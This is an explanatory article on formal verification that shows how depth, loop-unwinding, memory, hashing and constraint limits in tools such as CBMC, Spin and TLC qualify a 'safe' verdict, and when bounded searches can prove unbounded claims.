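# How search limits narrow what a safety certificate means

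## What does a verification tool claim when it reports "safe"?

Formal verification means proving mathematically, rather than only testing examples, that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers apply it to circuits and programs, and more recently to neural networks and the controllers and software agents that contain them. The proofs are usually too long to write by hand, so engineers use a program called a verifier. It takes a system and a requirement, searches for a way the system could break the requirement, and returns a verdict of safe, unsafe or unknown.

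A verifier often cannot check every case. A program that reads input can run in more ways than any computer could list, and a loop may have no maximum number of iterations. Tools therefore work under search limits, which are caps on depth, states, memory, time, numerical precision, samples or candidates that can end a search before it has covered every case. A "safe" verdict from such a search may hold only under a condition, called its qualifier, such as "for runs of at most 10 steps".

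Caps of this kind are common. Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, collected 2,005 verification set-ups from 24 open-source C and Rust projects and found an explicit cap on loop iterations in 54% of them. They noted the largest cap in each set-up, and the median was two. A cap of two is enough if the loop never needs more, and all 24 projects switch on a check for that. Someone who sees only the word "safe" cannot tell whether the check was on.

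### States, steps and bad states

Verifiers for software and hardware both model what they check as a transition system, which consists of states, a rule for which states the system may start in, and a rule for which state may follow which. In *Circuit-Based Program Verification*, Chien, Lee and colleagues (2026) write the two rules as logical formulas called Init and TR. Init is true of the starting states, and TR is true of a state, an input and a next state whenever the system permits that step. A program's state is the values of all its variables and the current place in the code. A run is a sequence of states that begins in a starting state and follows permitted steps.

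A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. In a transition system, this means that no run reaches a state marked "bad", such as one where the program reads past the end of an array. A counterexample is a concrete input or run that violates the property. In a transition system, it is a finite run from a starting state to a bad one.

"Safe" means safe with respect to whatever property someone wrote down. In *The C Bounded Model Checker*, Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig (2023) run CBMC, a widely used verifier for C programs, on a nine-line absolute-value function. It prints "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL" because the function contains no assertions to check. When they turn on the check for arithmetic overflow, the function fails on the input −2,147,483,648, whose positive counterpart does not fit into a signed 32-bit integer.

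The three verdicts have fairly settled meanings. According to *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (Baier, Beyer and colleagues, 2024), CPAchecker, another verifier for C, reports TRUE if it proves that the program satisfies the specification, FALSE if it proves that the program violates it, and UNKNOWN if it cannot decide within its resource limits and configuration. SV-COMP, the annual competition for such tools, uses the same three answers, and its *Call for Participation* also counts crashes, time-outs and exhausted memory as UNKNOWN.

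Accepting a verdict without evidence means trusting the verifier, a large program that may have bugs. A certificate is a verdict of "safe" together with the evidence for it, ideally a proof that a separate program can check. *IC3-Evolve* (2026) describes a system in which a language model keeps rewriting the search heuristics of a hardware verifier, so there is little reason to trust any particular version. When the rewritten verifier reports "unsafe", it must output a run, which a simulator replays to confirm that it ends in a bad state. When it reports "safe", it must output an inductive invariant, which is a condition that is true of every starting state, that no step can make false, and that no bad state satisfies. A separate checker validates the invariant. If either check fails, the system discards the new version, even if it is faster.

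A tool is sound if it never reports "safe" when the stated property fails. A method is complete if, given unlimited resources, it always reaches a verdict of safe or unsafe. Sources differ over whether a limited search can count as sound. *Incremental Symbolic Bounded Model Checking of Software Using Interval Methods via Contractors* (2020) requires a sound verifier to reason about all executions of a program, which a search that stops after k steps does not do. Course notes from the University of Washington call the same kind of search sound and complete within its bound. The two descriptions are consistent because they judge the search against different statements. A tool that stops at 10 steps is sound if it reports "safe for 10 steps", but not if it reports "safe" without stating that limit.

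### Two forms of the claim

Write X for the set of all cases that matter (all runs, all inputs, all array sizes) and P(x) for "the property holds in case x". What the user wants to know is

for all x in X, P(x).

What a limited search can establish when it finds nothing wrong is

for all x in X′, P(x),

where X′ is the part of X that the tool searched. Reinhard, Fasse and Jacobs (2023), in *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety*, give the pair for a program that sorts an array of size s. One proof covers all s and the other covers all s < 10. People like the second kind because a machine can produce it without help, and they justify it by the intuition that bugs tend to show up on small inputs. Reinhard and colleagues point out that nothing formal backs this intuition, and that bounded proofs "can easily convey a false sense of correctness". In some cases one can show that X′ is large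 enough for the second statement to imply the first (a limit with this property is a completeness threshold), but that takes an argument of its own.

A toy program illustrates the difference. Its state is a whole number n, which starts at 0. At each step the program receives one of two inputs from outside: "tick", which adds 1 to n, or "reset", which sets n back to 0. The bad state is n = 12. Reaching it takes twelve ticks in a row, so no run can fail before step 12.

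Suppose a verifier checks this counter to depth 10. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 input sequences of that length, and the highest value n reaches in any of them is 10. The search covers all of them and finds no counterexample. This proves that no run of at most 10 steps reaches 12, but the broader claim that no run reaches 12 is false.

If the depth is raised to 15, there are 32,768 input sequences, and 20 of them contain twelve ticks in a row. The verifier needs only one of these, so its verdict changes to "unsafe". The program and the property are the same as before, and the verdict changes only because X′ has grown.

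A repaired counter goes from 7 back to 0 by itself, so it can never reach 12. A search to depth 10 finds no counterexample for either this counter or the broken one. A search to depth 15 distinguishes the two, but for every depth k there is a broken counter that first fails at step k + 1, and a search to depth k cannot distinguish it from a correct one. Three short checks prove the repaired counter safe for runs of every length: the invariant n ≤ 7 holds at the start, every tick and reset preserves it, and it rules out 12.

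Real tools behave the same way. Kroening and colleagues include a small program that takes and releases a lock inside a loop with no useful upper limit on its iterations. With a limit of one iteration, CBMC finds no bug, but with a limit of two it finds a run that violates an assertion. The University of Washington notes run a teaching verifier on a loop that adds up the numbers below n, at limits from 0 to 8 iterations. Each time, the verifier prints "safe" and lists one path that was still inside the loop when it reached the limit. That program is correct. When the course changes one line to add an off-by-one error, the verifier still prints "safe" at limit 0 and reports the bug at limit 1.

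### Finding and not finding

A report of "safe" means that no run of the system ends badly, whereas "unsafe" means that at least one does. If the search is limited, "safe" covers only the runs within the limit, but a bad run found there still proves the system unsafe.

Anyone can check the counterexample from the depth-15 search by feeding the counter twelve ticks and watching n reach 12. The run is a fact about the program, regardless of how long the search took, what it skipped, or whether it was about to run out of memory.

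The validity of a proof that a separate program has checked also doesn't depend on the limits under which someone found it. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) gives AI agents the task of certifying that a circuit cannot reach its bad output within H steps. In one family of instances, the circuit is a small queue and H is between 20 and 23. The agent may use any solver to find its proof, because a standard checker then tests the proof and nobody has to trust the solver. A proof that passes fully establishes the claim about H steps but doesn't cover step H + 1. A short hand argument in the same paper shows that these queues never fail at any step, which is a stronger result than the certificate provides.

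So a search limit weakens only the inference from "none found" to "none exists". The depth-10 search of the counter shows only that there is no counterexample of at most 10 steps. According to the 2020 paper on incremental checking, the formula that the tool builds for a bound k has a solution if and only if there is a counterexample of length k or less. An unsolvable formula therefore does not rule out longer counterexamples.

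The two answers also come with different evidence. Pandey (2026), in *The Refutation Gap*, looks at claims that a circuit is the smallest possible. The claim that a circuit with m gates exists comes with a circuit that one can run, but the claim that no circuit with m − 1 gates exists usually comes with only a solver's report that it found no solution. Pandey went back to 121 such results and obtained checkable evidence for the negative half of each, using machine-checked proofs for 111 and a simple counting argument for the other 10. None of the original values turned out to be wrong, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

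The same imbalance appears in the rules of SV-COMP, which in 2026 gave tools 36,402 tasks on C programs, with 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory for each. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that every category of C program has a supported format for counterexamples. For memory safety, data races, and many programs with arrays or floating-point numbers, no supported format exists for the evidence behind a "safe". In those cases the organisers count a "safe" as correct whenever it matches the known answer, so a tool that stopped early and guessed right would score the same as one that had a proof. A correct "safe" earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 32, so guessing raises a tool's score only if it is right more than 16 times out of 17. The organisers can apply this penalty because they know the correct answers, which users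 outside the competition do not.

A checked proof still depends on the checker. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) treats safety as a "for all" statement in the logician's sense. It lists four conditions under which an accepted proof guarantees that the deployed system is safe, and the first is that the checker is sound. Soundness is itself a "for all" statement about a program. It is easier to believe when the checker is small, which is a good reason to keep the checker separate from the search.

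### What happens when the limit ends the search

A tool that reaches its limit without a counterexample can do one of three things, and only two of them hide a qualifier.

A verification tool can return "unknown". CPAchecker does this when it checks loops up to a fixed number of iterations: it answers TRUE only if that number covers every loop completely, and otherwise UNKNOWN. HornCraft, the verifier in *LLM-Assisted Bi-Approximate CHC Solving* (2026), lets a language model suggest pieces of a proof and checks them formally. It also returns "unknown" if its budget runs out before it finds a proof. People can misread this result, although it isn't misleading in itself. Pandey, for example, set a time budget for checking proofs, and was about to report the four instances that exceeded it as resisting certification. With the budget removed, all four passed in 333 to 440 seconds.

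A tool can also report success without saying that the result holds only within the search limit. CBMC's *Loop unwinding*, a training page, runs the tool on a program that fills an array of unspecified length, with each loop cut off after 10 iterations. CBMC prints "SUCCESS" next to the assertion. The page then considers an error on the 11th iteration and introduces an optional check that the cut-off was late enough, which fails for this program. Certora's *Loop Unrolling*, from the documentation of a verifier for smart contracts, shows a deliberately false rule passing. The rule says that a function that counts up to n and returns n always returns less than 5. It passes in the tool's "optimistic" mode, which ignores any run that needs more loop iterations than the limit allows. The default mode reports that the loop can exceed the limit. Certora keeps the optimistic mode because the default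 also rejects true rules about the same function, such as the rule that it returns n.

Some tools mention the qualifier, but not in the verdict. Diffblue's *CProver manual* says that CBMC prints a warning when someone limits loop iterations without also checking that the limit is high enough. A reader who receives only the last line of the output won't see that warning.

In the remaining case, the tool has changed the program, so even a counterexample needs checking. Diffblue's *Understanding Loop Unwinding* describes an option that lets runs leave a loop early, so that a search with a small limit can reach the code after a loop of 10,000 iterations. A run found this way is a real counterexample to the altered program, but the manual warns that it may not exist in the original. Replaying the run on the original program would show whether it does.

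Numerical tolerances also affect what "safe" means for neural networks. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP, the competition for neural network verifiers, accepted counterexamples that met the specification only to within a fixed tolerance, to allow for rounding errors. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, write that such a tolerance "changes the verification problem itself". Relaxing a property's constraints could create a counterexample where none existed, so one tool could prove the property, another could refute it, and both could in principle count as correct under the rules. In 2026 the organisers began testing submitted inputs against the original constraints with no tolerance. A counterexample whose output misses by at most 0.0001 still earns full points, but the organisers no longer accept it as evidence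 that another tool's proof was wrong.

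## What do depth and memory limits leave unchecked in model checking?

Model checking automatically searches a transition system for a run that reaches a bad state. Some model checkers turn all runs up to a certain length into one logical formula and pass it to a solver. These tools mostly run into limits on depth. Others visit states one at a time and record where they have been, so they mostly run into limits on memory. One can usually describe exactly what a depth limit leaves unchecked, such as "runs longer than 10 steps", but it is often much harder to describe what a shortage of memory leaves unchecked.

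### The formula for k steps

In the 1990s the leading model checkers stored sets of states in a compact graph, the binary decision diagram, which for many circuits outgrew the available memory. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (1999), in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, proposed bounded model checking instead: pick a length k, and write a formula that has a solution exactly when a counterexample of that length exists. A SAT solver, which is a program that looks for true/false values that satisfy a formula, then does the searching. For a safety property the formula is

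Init(s₀) ∧ TR(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ TR(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ Bad(s₁) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ)),

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and TR omits the inputs to keep the line short. Each of s₀ to sₖ is a full copy of the system's variables at one moment. Init(s₀) makes the first copy a starting state, and the k uses of TR make each later copy a permitted successor of the one before it. The bracket requires at least one of the k + 1 states to be bad. A solution therefore spells out a counterexample step by step. If there is no solution, no run of k steps passes through a bad state.

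*Bounded Model Checking*, a 2003 survey from the same group (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues), works through a case with k = 2. Two processes share a resource, and the state is two bits that record which of them is using it. The system starts at 00, and 11 is bad because both processes are then using the resource. The example includes a deliberate fault, a step from 10 to 11. With k = 1 there is no solution, since the system can only move from 00 to 01 or 10. With k = 2 the solver finds the path 00, 10, 11. For the broken counter of the previous section, Init is n = 0, Bad is n = 12, and the formula has no solution until k reaches 12.

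The formula requires k complete steps, so for k = 5 it misses a run that reaches a bad state at step 3 and can go no further. Biere and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every state has a successor. The usual practice of starting at k = 0 and raising k by one each time also avoids the problem, and it ensures that the first counterexample found is a shortest one.

According to the 2003 survey, the method typically beat decision diagrams for k up to about 60 to 80 clock cycles, depending on the circuit and the solver. A chip at 1 GHz runs 80 cycles in 80 nanoseconds. The survey acknowledges that the method cannot prove the absence of errors in most realistic cases, and presents it as an addition to the older tools. Chip makers still adopted it within about three years because it found bugs that the other tools could not reach.

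A finite run can't by itself violate a requirement that something good must eventually happen. The 1999 paper also gives an example of this, a three-bit register that should empty after three shifts, but the designer has fed in a 1 where a 0 belongs. With k = 2, the solver finds three states, all 111, with a step from the last back to an earlier one. The system can repeat that loop forever, so these three states prove that the register may never empty. If a run of k steps doesn't loop back, it doesn't show what happens at step k + 1.

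### Unrolling a loop

CBMC applies the method to C code and mainly limits loop iterations instead of steps. It replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body, each inside an "if" that tests the loop condition. It then gives every assignment a fresh variable. Lourenço, Frade and Pinto explain in *A Generalized Program Verification Workflow Based on Loop Elimination and SA Form* that this turns x = x + 1, which is useless as an equation, into a usable one such as x₂ = x₁ + 1. The final formula combines all these equations with the condition that at least one assertion is false.

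The following program is lightly simplified from the *Usage* documentation for ESBMC, another C verifier, which began as an offshoot of CBMC.

```
unsigned int x = any_value();
while (x > 0) x--;
assert(x == 0);
```

The program is correct, since the loop can only end when x is 0. With a limit of 3, unrolling gives

```
if (x > 0) {
  x--;
  if (x > 0) {
    x--;
    /* the third test of x > 0 belongs here */
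  }
}
assert(x == 0);
```

There are only two copies of the body because the limit counts tests of the condition, and a loop tests its condition once more than it runs its body. A CBMC training page, *What is loop unwinding*, warns that this confuses people and that goto-instrument, a companion program that can do the same unrolling, counts passes through the body instead. A limit of 10 therefore covers nine passes in CBMC and ten in goto-instrument. The starter kit that the page describes sets the limit to 1 for every loop, which allows no passes. If the set-ups that Kolyakov and colleagues collected count in CBMC's way, their median cap lets a loop body run once.

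### Assert, assume or carry on

Runs that start with x at 0, 1 or 2 finish inside the unrolled program. A run that starts at 3 or more reaches the end of the last copy with the loop unfinished. The tool can handle such a run in three ways, each of which gives a different result on this program.

| At the end of the last copy, the tool | Result for the countdown at limit 3 | What the result rests on |
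|---|---|---|
| asserts that the loop has ended | failure of the added assertion | a real run that needs more passes |
| assumes that the loop has ended | success | the starting values 0, 1 and 2 only |
| carries on to the next line | failure of "x == 0" | a run from 3 that leaves the loop with x at 1, which the original program cannot do |

The added assertion in the first row is an unwinding assertion. When it fails, the tool has found a run that needs more loop iterations than it unrolled. ESBMC prints such a run for this program, in which x starts at 3,170,305 and drops by one twice before the "unwinding assertion loop" check fails. Nothing is wrong with the program, and the failure means only that the limit is too low.

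Suppose someone changes the loop so that it stops after 500 passes. A run that starts at 501 then leaves the loop with x at 1, and the last line fails. At limit 3, all three options give the same results for this broken program as for the correct one. The "assume" option still reports success. The "carry on" option still reports that the last line fails, but the run it shows is the impossible one that starts at 3.

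Lourenço and colleagues prove that if a program unrolled with unwinding assertions meets its specification, the original program does too, and it also terminates. Diffblue notes that the limits then give a rough bound on worst-case running time. However, some correct programs never pass. Lourenço and colleagues give the example of the same countdown over whole numbers of any size, where no finite limit is enough. If the tool uses unwinding assumptions instead of assertions, a correct program passes at every limit, but an incorrect one may pass too. They say a bounded check must risk either raising false alarms or missing violations.

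The "assume" option can also hide every assertion failure after a loop. DePaul University's teaching page *CBMC Algorithm* shows that CBMC implements the option by inserting "assume (false)" after the last copy of the loop body, which discards every run that gets there. If a loop always runs 10,000 times and the limit is 10, no run reaches the code after the loop. Any assertion there passes, even "assert(0)", which fails every time the real program executes it.

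Continuing past the loop has the opposite weakness, since the runs it finds may be impossible. Diffblue says users can check a reported run by also turning on unwinding assertions. If the run violates none of them, the limit had no effect on it.

A failed unwinding assertion does not by itself show that the property holds up to the limit, although an older page of ESBMC instructions says it does. A tool may put all assertions, including the unwinding ones, into one formula, for which the solver returns a single failing run. That run may break only the unwinding assertion, while another run that the solver did not return breaks the real property after two passes through the loop. CBMC avoids this problem by giving a separate verdict for each assertion.

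### Which option the tools choose

CBMC currently generates unwinding assertions by default. Its *CHANGELOG* lists this change under version 6.0.0, along with the same change for goto-instrument and for JBMC, a related checker for Java. Debian's *cbmc* manual page explains that version 6.0 turned on a set of checks to make the tool easier for non-experts. A user can switch off unwinding assertions with "--no-unwinding-assertions", or the whole set with "--no-standard-checks".

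The earliest versions of CBMC also asserted by default that loops were fully unwound, so the DePaul example needs "--no-unwinding-assertions" to get the "assume" behaviour. Later versions added the check only on request, and *What is loop unwinding* tells readers to request it every time. A "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL" from CBMC 5 may therefore mean much less than the same result from CBMC 6, and readers need the command line as well as the output to find out. Diffblue's page on loop unwinding, last edited in February 2026, still describes the check as optional, although CBMC 6 runs it by default.

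ESBMC inserts unwinding assertions by default, and its documentation says that soundness requires them. Kani, a checker for Rust programs that uses CBMC as its engine, inserts them too. If the limit is too low, Kani reports a failed unwinding assertion, and Kani's *Loops, unwinding, and bounds* advises users to raise the limit until the failure goes away. If that takes too long, the tutorial suggests making the problem smaller, for instance by checking shorter arrays. This is sensible advice, but it moves the restriction into the test set-up that the user wrote. The unwinding assertion then passes and the output shows no failure, even though only short arrays were checked.

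None of these tools needs a limit for simple loops. CBMC, for example, can determine that a loop from 0 to 99 ends. When it can't determine that a loop ends and the user sets no limit, it keeps unrolling the loop until someone stops it or the computer runs out of resources, so the user gets no verdict.

Even when a sufficient limit is known, the check may take too long to finish. In *Kani*, Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026) try to verify a function that computes the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers. The function is part of Firecracker, the software that isolates customers' workloads on Amazon's cloud. Its loop can run at most 93 times, so they set the limit to 94, which covers every case. The check did not finish within an hour. When they replaced the unrolling with a loop invariant, they got a result in about half a second. The next section covers this technique with other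 unbounded proofs.

Franculescu (2026), in *Exploring The Relationship Between Unwind Bound and Model Checking Complexity in CBMC*, measured how complexity grows as the limit rises. It grew with the square of the limit for nested loops such as those in bubble sort. It grew exponentially for programs that rearrange linked data in memory, and the solver timed out at high limits. This growth is often a practical reason for people to keep their limits at two or three.

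### Limits without a check at the end

Unwinding assertions cover loops and recursion. The same tools have other limits that either have no comparable check or have one that users rarely hear about.

ESBMC can limit how often a program switches between threads. In an example from its documentation, two threads each add 1 to a shared counter ten times, under a lock, and the check allows at most two switches per thread. ESBMC examines 612 interleavings and prints "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL". The program appears to be correct, but the printed output doesn't include the limit of two.

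CBMC's "--depth" option cuts off every path after a given number of instructions. According to Debian, CBMC can also abandon a path when its formula gets too complex. Diffblue lists this complexity limit among the options that make CBMC print a warning. Debian also describes a limit on the size of linked input structures, which sets the pointers at a certain level to null. JBMC has a built-in maximum length for input arrays of unknown size.

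A cap on input size limits the search, but it is easy to overlook because it looks like part of the test. If a function crashes on lists of six elements and the set-up only builds lists of five, the checker can unwind every loop completely and pass every assertion without finding the crash.

### Visiting states one at a time

A state-by-state checker begins with the starting states and works outwards. It computes each state's successors, checks whether they are bad, and adds the ones it hasn't seen before to a table. When no new states are left, it has visited every state the system can reach. If none of them is bad, this proves the system safe for runs of any length, with no bound k. For the repaired counter, which goes from 7 back to 0, the search visits eight states and stops.

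Model checking is difficult because a system can have so many states. According to the 2003 survey, a circuit with n one-bit memory cells can have 2ⁿ states, so a 40-bit counter has over a trillion. Model checkers therefore have limits too. Two of the best known model checkers are Spin, which checks models of communicating processes, and TLC, which checks specifications written in TLA+, a mathematical language.

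Spin normally searches depth first, following one run as far as it can before backing up to try the alternatives. According to Spin's guide to its options, the default maximum depth is 10,000 steps, and the search becomes incomplete if a run goes further. Leidinger (2023), in *Re: ARC model specified in spinroot/promela*, a message to a FreeBSD mailing list, shows this happening with another developer's model of a caching algorithm. Spin printed "error: max search depth too small", then a summary that was headed "Full statespace search for" and ended with "depth reached 9999, errors: 0".

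"Full" in that heading describes how Spin stores states, and a truncated search gets the same heading as a complete one. The rest of the output shows that Spin had stored only one state. It also lists 13 of the 155 points in the main process as unreached, including an assertion that a certain list is empty. Spin therefore reported "errors: 0" without ever evaluating that assertion, and a script that checks only for "errors: 0" would record a pass.

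Such a run may not have covered everything up to 9,999 steps. Suppose the search first reaches some state after 9,990 steps. It stores the state, explores nine steps beyond it, and hits the limit. Later it reaches the same state by a route of only five steps, finds it in the table, and skips it. The search then misses a bad state 20 steps further on, even though that state is only 25 steps from the start. Spin's guide warns that with a lower depth limit there is no guarantee of finding a short error even if one exists. The optional "-i" setting makes the search revisit a state when it finds a shorter route to it. Breadth-first search, which visits all states at one distance before going on to the next, also avoids the problem. If it stops early, it has still covered every run up to the last distance it finished.

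Spin also has a counterpart to the unwinding assertion. The "-b" option, listed in Debian's *Pan.html*, makes it an error to exceed the maximum depth, but it is off by default.

Spin treats memory limits differently from depth limits. Users can set a memory limit in megabytes, and when the search reaches it, Spin reports this, prints suggestions for saving memory, and puts the warning "Search not completed" at the top of its summary. The summary in Leidinger's output, from a search that reached its depth limit, has no such warning.

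### Constraints in TLC

TLC searches breadth first and can keep its queue of unexplored states on disk, so depth is seldom the obstacle. But many TLA+ specifications have infinitely many states, because they contain counters that can grow forever or queues with no maximum length, and TLC would never finish checking them. The usual remedy is a state constraint, a condition the user writes in the configuration, such as "the queue holds at most three messages". TLC doesn't explore beyond any state that violates the constraint.

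With the constraint n ≤ 10, TLC explores the broken counter's states from 0 to 10. It also generates 11, which violates the constraint, so it never computes the step from 11 to 12. It then reports that model checking completed with no error found. That is true within the constraint, and TLC has done more than a ten-step search because it has covered runs of any length in which n stays at or below 10. But the constraint appears only in the configuration file.

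Users also shrink models by choosing small values for constants, such as three servers, two clients, and two possible messages. The search is then exhaustive for three servers but doesn't show whether the result holds for five. A constraint or a small constant can be reasonable, and the person who wrote it often knows why the omitted states shouldn't matter, but TLC's final message doesn't include that reasoning.

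### Storing hashes instead of states

Each state in Leidinger's run took 2,124 bytes, so ten million of them would need about 21 GB before compression. To save space, a checker can store a hash of each state, a short number computed from the state's contents. TLC does this in every run, using 64-bit hashes called fingerprints, and Spin offers it as an option.

Two different states can have the same hash. When the search reaches the second one, it finds the hash already in the table and treats the state as visited. It doesn't explore that state's successors, so it misses any part of the system reachable only through that state.

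The probability is easy to estimate if the hashes behave like random numbers. Among n states there are about n²/2 pairs, and any one pair has the same 64-bit hash with probability 1/2⁶⁴. The expected number of matching pairs is therefore

n² / 2⁶⁵.

For a billion states, the expected number of colliding pairs is 10¹⁸ / (3.69 × 10¹⁹), or about 0.027, so the chance of at least one collision is roughly 2.7%. The expected number grows with the square of n. The chance of a collision is about 0.027% for 100 million states and about 93% for ten billion, where the expected number of colliding pairs is 2.7.

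A collision hides a defect only if every route to the bad state goes through a state that the search skipped. So the chance that hashing hides a defect in a billion-state system is at most 2.7%, and probably far lower. TLC prints its own estimate of the collision probability at the end of each run, while most tools don't give such an estimate for their limits. Users can also repeat the search with a different hash function, and Spin has 32. If the two functions are independent, the chance that both runs have a collision is about 0.07%.

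Shorter hashes are much riskier. Spin's "hash-compact" mode stores 32 to 56 bits per state, 48 by default. If Spin distinguishes states only by those 48 bits, the expected number of colliding pairs is 0.18 for ten million states and about 18 for 100 million.

### Two bits per state

Spin's most extreme way to save memory is bitstate hashing, which keeps one long row of bits, all 0 at the start, instead of storing states or their hashes. For each state it reaches, Spin computes two hashes (the default number, according to Debian) and uses them as positions in the row. If either bit is 0, the state must be new, so Spin sets both bits to 1 and explores it. If both are already 1, Spin treats the state as visited, but sometimes other states set those bits and Spin has never visited this one.

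With m bits, k hash functions and n states visited so far, the share of bits set to 1 is about 1 − e^(−kn/m). The chance that Spin mistakes a new state for one it has already visited is that share raised to the power k. Spin's guide gives a default row of 2²⁷ bits, or 16 MB. With two hash functions, about 14% of the bits are 1 after ten million states, and the next new state has a 1.9% chance of being mistaken for an old one. The chance is lower earlier in the search and averages about 0.66% over the whole run, so Spin would wrongly skip about 66,000 of the ten million states. However, the row takes up less than a thousandth of the 21 GB needed to store complete states of Leidinger's size.

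The guide also suggests giving the row at least as many bits as there are reachable states, for example 2²³ bits for fewer than 8 million states. This is only a bare minimum. If a search with that setting came across 8 million states, by the same estimate it would mistake about 36% of them for states it had already visited.

At the end of a bitstate run, Spin prints a "hash factor", which is the number of bits divided by the number of states stored, and recommends a value above 100. At 100, with two hash functions, the search skips about one state in 7,600. The ten-million-state run above has a hash factor of about 13. The hash factor makes the search look somewhat more complete than it is, because it uses only the number of states that Spin stored. If a skipped state was the only way into some region of the system, Spin never counted the states in that region, and neither the hash factor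 nor the formula above accounts for them.

Counterexamples from a bitstate search don't have these problems. Even in this mode, Spin keeps the complete states of the run it is following, so when it reports an error it can write out the whole run for the user to replay. The guide recommends bitstate hashing as a last resort when memory runs out, and as a quick first pass to see whether a model has errors.

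## When does a bounded search prove an unbounded claim?

A bounded search sometimes proves a claim about runs of any length. The simplest case is a passed unwinding assertion, but this works only for loops that end. Many systems, such as network switches, are designed to run indefinitely, so a depth limit always cuts their runs short. To prove an unbounded claim about such a system, one has to show that longer runs cannot reach anything bad that the shorter ones missed.

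### Completeness thresholds

A completeness threshold for a system and a property is any number k with this guarantee: if no run of at most k steps violates the property, then no run violates it at all. Clarke, Kroening and colleagues (2005), in *Computational challenges in bounded model checking*, write it as

M ⊨ₖ φ → M ⊨ φ,

where M is the system, φ is the property, and ⊨ₖ means that no run of at most k steps violates φ. The name comes from model checking, where people call a method complete if it misses no bugs. Reinhard (2024), in *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software*, remarks that "soundness threshold" would make more sense to people who verify programs, because a search up to the threshold can report "safe" without a qualifier and be right.

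For the broken counter, which first fails at step 12, the smallest threshold is 12. For a safe system it is 0, because the conclusion that the system is safe is true however little the search covers. Anyone who knew the smallest threshold would therefore already know almost everything they could learn from the search, and Clarke and colleagues note that finding it is at least as hard as checking the property. Researchers instead use larger thresholds that are easier to justify, which they usually calculate from the system's structure alone, ignoring which states are bad.

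### Diameters

The distance from one state to another is the smallest number of steps needed to get there. The diameter of a finite system is the largest distance between any two reachable states, counting only pairs where a path exists. If a bad state is reachable, the shortest run to it is no longer than the diameter, so a search to that depth finds it. Measuring distances only from the starting states is enough, and can give a smaller number.

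The repaired counter goes from 7 back to 0, so the state farthest from the start is 7, which takes seven ticks to reach. A search to depth 7 therefore proves the counter safe for runs of every length, and the earlier search to depth 10 was more than deep enough. The broken counter has no finite diameter because n can grow without limit.

The recurrence diameter is the length of the longest path that never visits a state twice. It is at least as large as the diameter and can be much larger. If a system has 1,000 states and can step from any of them to any other, its diameter is 1 and its recurrence diameter is 999.

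Requirements that something good must eventually happen need a search up to the recurrence diameter, because a violation is a path into a loop that avoids the good event forever. Kroening, Ouaknine and colleagues note in *Linear Completeness Thresholds for Bounded Model Checking* that this threshold, like the diameter for safety requirements, is the best possible in the worst case without further knowledge of the system, though the smallest threshold for a particular system may be orders of magnitude lower. They also construct more complicated requirements whose thresholds grow exponentially.

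Both diameters are often too large to use. A circuit with a 32-bit counter starting at 0 can have a diameter of 4,294,967,295, whereas the 2003 survey put the practical range of bounded model checking at about 60 to 80 steps.

These bounds are also hard to compute. Finding the diameter takes time polynomial in the number of states, but each extra bit of memory can double that number. An ordinary SAT solver is also a poor fit, because "no shorter path exists" is a statement about all paths and requires a solver that handles such statements. The recurrence diameter suits a SAT solver better. The solver searches for a path of k steps through k + 1 different states, and k is raised until no such path exists. The usual formula compares every pair of states on the path, or 5,050 pairs for 100 steps.

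Clarke and colleagues reduced this overhead by sorting the states within the formula and comparing only neighbours. On an artificial test with a recurrence diameter of 100, the solver took 2.8 seconds to show that no loop-free path was longer, compared with 4.3 seconds when every pair of states was compared. They could not find an industrial circuit that was deep enough for sorting to help but shallow enough for bounded model checking to finish.

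Even a known threshold may take a lot of computation to reach, because the formula for k steps does not record which states have been visited. Clarke and colleagues draw a chain of "diamonds", at each of which the path splits in two and joins again. Thirty diamonds give about a billion paths. A state-by-state checker visits each state once or twice, while a SAT solver could in the worst case consider every path. Modern solvers avoid most of that work, but they are not guaranteed to.

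Unbounded claims are much easier to prove for some hardware. Clarke and colleagues identify counters as the main cause of very long loop-free paths, and cite a study of circuit components in which about 25% had a diameter below 20. For those components, a search that engineers would run anyway to look for bugs also proves the unbounded claim if it finds none.

### Induction over several steps

Ordinary induction can prove a system safe by checking that no starting state is bad and that no step leads from a good state to a bad one. If both checks succeed, no run of any length reaches a bad state. But the second check can fail even for a safe system, because it covers every good state, including those the system can never reach.

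In *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000) strengthen this to what people now call k-induction:

- **Base case:** no run has a bad state among its first k states.
- **Step:** no sequence of k good states in a row, reachable or not, leads to a bad state.

When k = 1, k-induction is ordinary induction. Sheeran and colleagues call this case depth 0, so the number given for the same proof may differ between papers.

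Take a system with five states:

```
start -> 0 -> 1 -> 2 -> back to 0
         3 -> 4 (bad)
```

The system is safe, since nothing leads from the cycle to 3 or 4. One-step induction still fails to prove it. The base case passes because state 0 is good, but the inductive step fails because state 3 is also good and leads to 4, which is bad. Two-step induction succeeds. Its base case passes because the only run starts with 0 and 1, both good. Its inductive step could fail only if two good states in a row were followed by 4. The second of them would have to be 3, and no state leads to 3.

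When the step fails, the tool can show the sequence that caused the failure, here 3 followed by 4. This sequence doesn't begin in a starting state, so it doesn't prove the system unsafe. The tool should report "unknown", and the usual response is to try a larger k.

If the system can also step from 3 to itself, two-step induction fails, because 3, 3, 4 is a permitted sequence. A larger k doesn't help, because for any k the system could stay at 3 for k states and then move to 4.

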